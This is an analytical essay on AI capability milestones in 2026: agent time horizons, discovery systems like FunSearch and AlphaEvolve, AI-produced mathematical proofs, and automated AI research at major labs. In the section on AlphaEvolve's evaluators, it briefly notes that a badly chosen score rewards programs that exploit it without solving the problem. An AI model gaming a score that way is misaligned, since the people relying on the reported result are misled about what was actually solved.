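In spring 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 recreated gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands for analyzing evolutionary trees. Epoch AI guessed that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same. At 40 hours a week, that is 7 to 57 times the 12-hour time horizon METR had estimated for the model.

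The project suited an agent unusually well. The agent could run the original program to get the right output for any input, so it could find almost every mistake by itself. Many of the commands are also partly independent, so the project is somewhat like the collections of short tasks that METR refuses to count as long tasks. And gotree's code is public, so the model may have been trained on it. The result is still not trivial, because the agent had to organize thousands of lines into a working program. Other agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler in the same period, also from very exact specifications and also with imperfections.

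MirrorCode is good evidence that agents had completed some weeks-long software projects by spring 2026. METR helped build it, so it isn't a fully independent check, but its tasks are different. They show that a model can complete tasks longer than its average horizon when feedback is plentiful.

### When agents reached "several days"

OpenAI's phrase could mean that an agent takes actions over several days of clock time, or that it does work that would take a person several days. The first is a weak test, since a program that checks a website every hour for a week would pass it. METR measures the second, which is closer to what an employer would pay for. It counts working time, so two days are 16 hours and a full week is 40.

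Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon reaches 40 hours after

3.6 × log₂(40/16) ≈ 4.8 months

That puts it around September or October, which agrees with the work week METR reported in November. This is only a consistency check, because the doubling time comes from the same update.

An 80% success rate takes longer. If the 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, it reaches any given length 3.6 × log₂ 5.5, or about 8.9 months, later. METR has found similar growth in both horizons, which gives some support for holding the ratio fixed. The same arithmetic gives dates for other lengths:

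| Length of task | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Spring 2025 | Around the start of 2026 |
| 8 hours (one working day) | February 2026 | Fall 2026 |
| 16 hours (two days) | Spring 2026 | Early 2027 |
| 24 hours (three days) | Summer 2026 | Spring 2027 |
| 40 hours (five days) | Fall 2026 | Mid-2027 |

Only the 50% dates for 1, 8 and 16 hours are based directly on METR's estimates for particular models. The other dates are rough illustrations, because they start from a lower bound measured on a task suite that METR considers unreliable above 16 hours.

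By this calculation, agents became able to complete several days of work with 50% reliability sometime between spring and fall 2026, about two years after o1-preview. Under OpenAI's stricter definition, level 3 therefore came after level 2, but agents had probably not reached level 3 with 80% reliability by December 2026.

Time horizons are growing so fast that if every one were wrong by a factor of 2.3, these dates would move by only about four months. The type of work matters far more. A factor of 33, like the one Naam found for research at OpenAI, would delay the dates by at least a year and a half, and screen-based work lags by a similar amount. Agents might therefore be able to do a week of well-specified programming in fall 2026 but not a week of ordinary office work until 2028.

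## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and other discovery systems

OpenAI's ladder puts innovators one rung above agents, but AI made discoveries before agents could carry a long project through, which would not be expected if innovation required agency. Google DeepMind reported its first mathematical discoveries with a language model in December 2023, when the best models failed on nearly all the software issues in SWE-bench. Agents could not complete long projects until 2026. The discoveries came from a discovery system, which proposes many candidate solutions and keeps those that an automatic evaluator scores highest.

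### How FunSearch works

The system was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, built for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. FunSearch doesn't ask a language model for the solution itself. It asks for a short program that produces one:

1. People write an evaluator, which scores any candidate solution, and a skeleton, which is a working program with one function left to improve. The first version of that function can be trivial.
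2. The software picks two earlier versions of the function, usually short ones with high scores. It puts them in a prompt, followed by the heading of a new version with no code under it.
3. The model writes the missing code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. It discards programs that crash, take too long or produce invalid output, and it scores the rest.
5. The software stores the scored programs and goes back to step 2.

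The software also divides the programs into separate groups. Every four hours, it replaces the programs in the worst half of the groups with copies of good programs from the others. This keeps the whole search from getting stuck on one mediocre idea.

FunSearch used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and its results took about a million samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one, and found that the exact choice made little difference. They thought the model used little context about the problem and served mainly as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas".

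### The cap-set result

The card game Set is a simple version of the problem FunSearch became known for. Each of its 81 cards has four features, such as color and shape, with three possible values each. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards.

Mathematicians ask the same question for any number of features, which they call dimensions. A collection without a set is called a cap set, and they know the largest possible size of one only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 cards and far too many collections to check one by one.

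FunSearch's skeleton ranks all the cards by priority, then adds each card in order unless it completes a set. The model only had to improve the function that calculates the priorities, and the function's score was the size of the final collection. FunSearch found a cap set of size 512 in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025).

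A related question is how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions rises. Pairing every member of one cap set with every member of another gives a cap set in more dimensions, so a cap set of 512 in eight dimensions gives one of 512² in sixteen. Repeating this shows that the size grows by a factor of at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, per dimension in the long run. Better constructions had already raised this lower bound to 2.2180, and mathematicians had proved that the factor is at most 2.756.

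FunSearch first raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read its program and noticed that it treated 12 coordinates as four symmetrical groups of three. Restricting the search to solutions with this kind of symmetry raised the bound to 2.2202, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe as the largest improvement in 20 years. About four-fifths of the gain came after people spotted the symmetry.

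FunSearch's cap set results have lasted reasonably well. Its 512 record still stood in November 2026, and *Large caps in 𝔽₃⁹ and 𝔽₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) built a record cap set of 1,104 in nine dimensions from three layers, two of which are equivalent to FunSearch's set. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) used a different construction to raise the lower bound on the growth constant to 2.2292. Since FunSearch, the bound has risen by about four times as much as FunSearch raised it.

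### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a much more general version of FunSearch, in May 2025. It uses the same loop, but Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list several additions:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One Python function of up to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips in parallel |
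| Samples needed | A million or more | Thousands |
| Language model | A small code model, with no benefit from a larger one | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, with better results from stronger models |
| Material in the prompt | Earlier programs | Also instructions, research papers and test results |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications. It works when the entries are complex numbers, which can include the square root of −1. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. Other methods already used fewer than 49, but they don't work on blocks, so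 they can't be reused to multiply larger matrices.

The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimization program that looks for multiplication methods, and AlphaEvolve rewrote the program, which then found the method with 48 multiplications. Over 15 rounds, AlphaEvolve added, among other changes, random noise to widen the search and a penalty that pushed the numbers toward whole and half values. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications that version reached.

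Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves 2%, but the saving compounds for larger matrices. To multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the method splits them six times and needs (48/49)⁶ as many multiplications, about 12% fewer. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that this had much practical value. A complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the count for matrices of real numbers would be between 50 and 144. Davis also pointed out that far better methods for enormous matrices were already known in theory.

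Other researchers soon removed the first objection with *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which appeared in June 2025. But the practical benefit is still unproven. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the number of additions and other fast operations to 204 but does not claim a measured speedup. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem.

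Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size, with all of them touching it. The previous record was 592, and the proven upper limit is 868. Davis complained that Google DeepMind had published the statements of only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, which makes it hard to tell what kinds of problem it fails on.

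The results inside Google are easier to value. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centers. Google uses the rule in all of them, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of their computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up an operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. It reduced the time needed for such tuning from months of engineers' work to days of experiments.

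### Successors in 2026

Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips by May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In work with the sequencing company PacBio, AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects errors in DNA readings, which reduced scientists' errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also designed circuits for Google's quantum processor that had one-tenth the error of earlier circuits. Google made the system generally available to cloud customers in July, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025). Outside Google, the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

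In November 2026 Google DeepMind replaced the fixed loop with teams of Gemini 4 agents. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush used them to improve programs for future quantum computers (*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, 2026). Many of these programs are too large to test on any existing machine, so the agents had to prove them correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the agents cut the estimated computing resources needed for a fusion calculation by a factor of 11.8 and made a common subroutine 290 times faster (*谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法*, 2026). People still chose the direction, wrote the specifications and supervised the agents.

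This later work used real agents, so it can't show that discovery is possible without them. FunSearch and the 2025 version of AlphaEvolve are better tests of that claim.

### AlphaProof and the AI co-scientist

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, searches for proofs in Lean. A language model suggests the next step of a proof, a search explores the most promising continuations, and reinforcement learning rewards proofs that Lean accepts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because a proof either works or doesn't, so the evaluator can't rank failed attempts by how close they came. AlphaProof avoids this problem by learning to estimate how promising an unfinished proof is.

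AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. A companion system for geometry solved a fourth, and together their solutions were enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. Because the problems already had solutions, this is evidence of reasoning rather than discovery.

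Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, works on questions that no program can score. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Several Gemini agents then propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament of paired comparisons. People test the most promising hypotheses in the laboratory. In one project, the system suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukemia, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in laboratory tests. In another, it proposed how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. This matched a result that a team at Imperial College London had obtained but not yet published.

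| System | What people supply | What the system decides | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Problem, evaluator and skeleton | The code of one function | The evaluator |
| AlphaEvolve | Problem, evaluator and first program | How to rewrite the parts of the program that people marked | The evaluator |
| AlphaProof | A statement in Lean | Every step of the proof | Lean |
| AI co-scientist | A research goal | Which hypotheses to propose and how to rank them | People's experiments |

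The AI co-scientist has the most freedom of the four, but it also depends most on people to find out whether it is right.

### Why search needs so little agency

A single unrepaired error can ruin an agent's long task, but a failed attempt in a discovery system wastes only computing time because the evaluator discards it.

Suppose a discovery takes 15 successive improvements, and the model finds each one in one attempt out of 200. The software saves every improvement, so the search takes 15 × 200 = 3,000 attempts on average. Without an evaluator, the model would have to make all 15 improvements in a row, and it would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁴ attempts. Real searches are less orderly, since an early improvement may lead to a dead end, but the example shows how a model that is wrong 99.5% of the time can still produce something new and correct.

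Ordinary software runs the search loop, and each call to the model ends after one proposed change. The search can therefore last for days without the model needing to remember a plan or recover from its own mistakes. This makes a discovery system much easier to build than a dependable agent, if someone can write the evaluator.

### Instrument or innovator

A form of level 4 arguably came before level 3. FunSearch found a cap set that no mathematician had known, and AlphaEvolve found a matrix multiplication method that people had failed to find for 56 years. By METR's measure, no model could complete day-long software tasks at least half the time until early 2026, more than two years after FunSearch.

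Google calls AlphaEvolve a "coding agent", which would mean its discoveries involved agency. The system as a whole does pursue a score over many steps and react to the results. But its language model never chooses what to do next, and it can't run a different test or give up on a problem. Davis wrote that AlphaEvolve is "no more an agent than a desk calculator". If a fixed loop were enough to make a system an agent, level 3 would require almost nothing of the model.

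The main objection to calling these systems innovators is that people decided which problems were worth solving and wrote the programs that recognized success. Novikov and colleagues describe the same division of work, with a human defining "what" and AlphaEvolve working out "how". The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them.

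Writing the evaluator can be a large part of the research. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. A badly chosen score rewards programs that exploit it without solving the problem. Davis asked Google DeepMind to publish how much human time and how many failed attempts its results took. Without those figures, readers cannot tell how much AlphaEvolve contributed.

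OpenAI's internal document describes innovators only as "AI that can aid in invention", a standard that a tool can meet. Google DeepMind quotes Tao describing AlphaEvolve as a tool that lets mathematicians quickly test ideas and look for counterexamples. Axios noted in 2024 that OpenAI's levels don't mention AI acting on its own initiative, so the wording doesn't require an innovator to choose its own problem.

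This reply works, but it would also count much narrower programs. A SAT solver, an ordinary program for logical puzzles, had produced the growth bound that FunSearch beat. AlphaTensor, a specialized DeepMind system, found new ways to multiply matrices in October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If aiding in invention is enough, specialized AI reached level 4 before OpenAI had a product on level 1. A defender of the ladder could fairly answer that OpenAI meant it to describe general-purpose models, which would exclude AlphaTensor and perhaps FunSearch, whose model was specialized for code, but not AlphaEvolve. The physicist Mario Krenn told Scientific American that AlphaEvolve was the first successful demonstration of new discoveries by general-purpose language models.

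OpenAI's spokesperson used a somewhat stricter definition, AI that comes up with new innovations. AlphaEvolve qualifies if a system only has to find the solution, but not if it must also find the problem. None of the four systems meets Altman's definition of an innovator, which resembles a scientist. But his definition requires long independent work, so agency comes before innovation by definition, and the order is no longer a prediction that evidence could test.

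The threshold for agents matters as much as the threshold for innovation. ReAct showed a language model taking actions in October 2022, 14 months before FunSearch, so agents came first if both thresholds are low. Innovation came first only if its threshold is low and the threshold for agents is high. The claim that innovation requires agency has less support than the claim that agents came first, because FunSearch made its discoveries without using any of the agents that already existed.

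## Mathematical discoveries by general models in 2026

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve needed people to write a program that scored every attempt. In 2026, general-purpose models began to solve open problems without such a program. A model received a problem in words, chose its own approach and wrote a proof. These results are the best evidence so far that AI has reached level 4, but they vary a lot in how much agency they required.

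### Erdős problems and counterexamples

Many of the early results concerned a list of 1,179 conjectures by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős, which range from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tracks them on a website. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems there changed from "open" to "solved", or five to six a month, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Some of the solutions were already years old.

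Language models then helped people solve several minor long-standing problems, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes. At least one solution impressed experts with its elegance. Jared Lichtman, a leading authority on the problem, said that GPT-5.4 Pro's proof belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume that holds the most beautiful proof of every theorem. Mo Putera, who relayed this comment, added that mathematicians also invent definitions and concepts, which is a different skill from proving theorems.

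Larger results followed in the spring and summer. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected the number to grow only slightly faster than *n*. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that on July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and credited Claude Fable 5 with helping to find it. The conjecture holds that if polynomial formulas for moving points meet a simple condition, other polynomial formulas can always reverse them. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more disproofs from the last days of July, one of a 30-year-old conjecture and the other of a 153-year-old conjecture named after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell.

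All four of these results are disproofs. Like FunSearch's cap sets, a counterexample is often hard to find but easy to check, so in July a skeptic could still have said that general models were doing a cleverer version of FunSearch's search.

### Ten results in August and 372 in October

On August 1, OpenAI published results by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra on ten open problems. For one problem, the model constructed the first known non-sofic group. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and a group is sofic if rearrangements of finitely many objects can imitate it as closely as desired. Nobody had known whether every group is sofic.

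Another result concerns sets of points in which every pair is joined by a line in one of *k* colors. With enough points, there must be a triangle whose sides are all the same color. The model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than any exponential function of *k*. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

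OpenAI said the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated the arguments into Lean.

Gowers doubted that the models were better than people at every part of mathematics. He argued that they work so fast that they would otherwise have produced many more results. Eight weeks later, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

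According to OpenAI, almost all of these results came from a single agent working from a single prompt (reported in Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000.

The models used techniques that people had invented, sometimes in unexpected places. The mathematician Roman Sauer found a trick from two papers, one of them his own, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. He still called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

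About 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement matches the original problem. The results without Lean proofs are less certain. OpenAI withdrew three of them after someone found a sign error, and 14 others in the release needed repairs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Their distribution depends on the points where the zeta function equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros lie on the vertical line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2.

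OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10²⁴, these limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹². OpenAI said that the 7/8 result did not come from its usual procedure, and Leech and colleagues took this to mean that the model worked on it for far longer than three hours.

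On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. He posted it as Lean code instead of a research paper (TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026)). The proof took up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A second version, posted on November 25, needed only 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length.

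Alpöge says he guided the approach to this proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Because of its size, the proof also took much more organizing than a typical October result. It is therefore the strongest example of a discovery that required sustained agency, though a person clearly helped set the direction.

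### Matrix multiplication and linear programming

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method is for 4-by-4 matrices, but mathematicians also study how the number of operations grows for very large matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest ω for which two *n*-by-*n* matrices can be multiplied in about *n*^ω operations.

| Exponent | Source | Increase in work when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
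| 3 | School method | 8 times |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 times |
| 2.371 | Best known method in 2024 | 5.2 times |
| 2.25 | OpenAI's model, October 2026 | 4.8 times |
| 2 | What many researchers expected | 4 times |

OpenAI's model found a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, for multiplying matrices of complex numbers. Within weeks, Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to every number system in which division works, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. At the end of October, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka (2026) explained the proof and gave a concrete algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

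On November 24, OpenAI released the model's 111-page proof that no method can do better. The proof is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But another new result limits how small such networks can become, and the repeated shrinking would take them below that limit.

AlphaEvolve could not have produced this proof by its usual search. An evaluator can count the multiplications in one candidate method, but a lower bound must hold for every possible method. Lean has verified that the exponent is exactly 9/4 for programs that add, subtract and multiply. The written proof also covers division.

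The theorem has no practical use at ordinary sizes. Its lower bound is *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up, which is only 12 for 4-by-4 matrices, so it can't be used to determine whether AlphaEvolve's count of 48 can be reduced to 47.

OpenAI says an internal model produced most of the material in its collection, which had grown to 730 manuscripts by late November (凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026)). The average of three hours per result covers the whole collection, and a long proof that depends on several companion papers may have taken far longer.

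Also on November 24, OpenAI released a solution to one of the main open problems in linear programming. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity under linear limits, for example the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. Fast algorithms already existed, but their number of arithmetic steps depended on how many digits the numbers had. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means its number of steps depends only on the number of variables and limits and doesn't grow too quickly with them. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimization, described the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

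The other result in Huiberts' title concerns many-dimensional shapes with flat sides, such as the set of allowed solutions to a linear program. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that a fairly short path along the edges of such a shape always connects any two corners. OpenAI's model disproved this, and Lean verified the disproof. The popular simplex method moves along edges from corner to corner, so the disproof means that it can't always be fast from every starting corner, and that an algorithm that is always fast can't rely on following edges.

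### How many problems fell, and of what kind

In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI had probably sped up mathematics but that the gain was hard to measure. Researchers in some areas were posting twice as many papers as a year earlier, which shows little about the papers' value.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, offered a better measure in December. The analysis, published on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and then checks which ones mathematicians or AI systems have resolved. It found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any earlier year was four.

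The ranking is useful because it doesn't depend on which successes companies announce. It measures attention, though, so it favors famous problems over difficult ones that few people write about. Some of the solutions also came from people with heavy AI assistance, so the count shows how much mathematics changed but doesn't isolate the models' contribution.

djbinder also found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. They made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. OpenAI's October release gives nearly the same figure, 78 out of 372 problems, or 21%. The disproofs of July were therefore a poor guide to what came next, and Gowers had already pointed out in August that models could also prove difficult statements.

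### Success rates and human help

Even the best models fail on most open problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 of them for the October release. The model made progress on 9% and fully solved about 6%.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested public models under stricter conditions. Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. Each model had to prove or disprove them in Lean without human guidance, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

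Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per solution. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten solutions in August works out at $200 each, but it covers only the tokens needed for those ten. If GPT-6 Astra had used its whole budget on the Erdős problems, each of its two solutions would have cost about $10,000, including the failed attempts.

How much people contributed is harder to establish. Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the AI unambiguously supplied the core ideas. It excluded one solution because an author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. By that standard, Alpöge's proof might not count either. Similar uncertainty led to a public dispute over credit in September, when OpenAI announced that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow.

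The October results are more plausibly the model's own work, if a single prompt was enough. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so readers can check this only for those ten. People had already stated all of the problems, often decades earlier.

### Why laboratory science is slower

Models have also been useful in science outside mathematics, most clearly where a calculation can settle the question. OpenAI describes a collaboration with physicists in which GPT-5.2 suggested a formula for interactions between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. An internal model proved the formula, and the physicists checked it without needing an experiment.

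A claim about a living cell or a new material can't be confirmed until someone runs an experiment. People had to test the leukemia drugs suggested by Google's AI co-scientist on cancer cells, and success in a dish is only a first step toward showing that a drug helps patients.

Mathematical results can arrive much faster than biological ones even when the ideas are equally good. OpenAI's model made progress on about one problem in 11. If every attempt took three hours, it would get one result for about every 32 hours of computing, and many copies could work at once. If a model's biological hypotheses were also right one time in 11 but each test took two weeks, a laboratory running the tests in sequence would need about five months for each confirmed result. It could run them in parallel only with more equipment, materials and staff.

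Because this kind of delay comes from the field rather than the model, AI could reach level 4 in mathematics years before it does in biology. Practical uses may arrive in a different order. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to emerge once people understood the ideas in them.

### Did innovation need agents?

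The dates fit OpenAI's ladder fairly well. METR's 50% time horizon reached two days of software work in spring 2026 and a week by fall. The large mathematical results began in May and peaked in October and November. A defender of the ladder could say that models first learned to keep working on a long task and then applied that ability to research. An agent that got stuck in loops, as Auto-GPT did, could hardly have used millions of tokens on a problem and produced a proof. The Riemann proof supports this reading best, because Claude had to keep an enormous project coherent.

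Most of the results came about in a way that fits the assumed order less well. The typical October result took one prompt and about three hours. Nobody changed the instructions during that time, and the model could not do any damage that was hard to undo. When models of the same generation were given the ordinary work of Epoch AI's staff, they did not meet its standard for employees, and METR found them weaker on tasks that require judgment. If innovation required dependable agents, the models should have mastered that ordinary work first.

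The two readings are compatible if "agency" covers two abilities. Persistence is the ability to keep working for a long time, notice mistakes and try another approach, and mathematical research clearly needs it. Dependability is the ability to get nearly every task right even when the goal is unclear. Mathematicians don't need an AI system to be dependable, because they can discard failed proofs. A 91% failure rate would make an agent useless for processing expense claims, but a model that fails on 91% of open problems is still extraordinarily good at mathematics.

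So general models became innovators in mathematics after they had learned to persist but before they were dependable. That supports a weak version of the ladder's order, in which some agency comes before innovation, but not the stronger claim that AI must master level 3 before reaching level 4. The Riemann proof comes closest to Altman's stricter definition of an innovator, but a mathematician guided Claude's approach, and people had been refining the question for 167 years.

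## Automated AI research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Most of the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 had been posed by people long before. AI research has fewer ready-made questions, so someone has to decide which ideas are worth testing. They also have to write the code, run experiments for days and judge whether the results mean anything. The work therefore needs both the agency of level 3 and the innovation of level 4.

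### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set itself the goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would also set its own research questions and need less supervision, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

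This definition of an intern doesn't specify a success rate or limit human help. More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. High-level research planning made up a minimal share of the work that researchers delegated to agents.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn described this as more than three days of research output, but Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that it measures only how long the agents run. A day an agent spends on unusable experiments counts as much as a day that produces a discovery. The median researcher spent over $600 a day on computing for agents, while a researcher at the 90th percentile spent over $7,000, so a minority of heavy users probably accounts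 for much of the agent time.

In mid-August, OpenAI researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handled most of those problems.

OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that by then agents could, without human help, complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If the two to four hours are human working time, the agents did about as well on these tasks as the best models do on METR tasks 10 to 20 times as long. A system with this record could sometimes finish a task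 of several days and so meet OpenAI's definition, but nobody could rely on it to do so unsupervised.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has also reported that the amount of code each of its engineers contributed per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, though the company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

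METR tried to measure the effect on the models instead. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

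The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores on it rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
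| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

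METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Anthropic's researchers had seen only "signs of life". If METR is right on both points, most of the speed-up came from AI helping people with research they were still directing.

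Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. The public can therefore see a measured change in a benchmark index but must largely trust METR's explanation of it.

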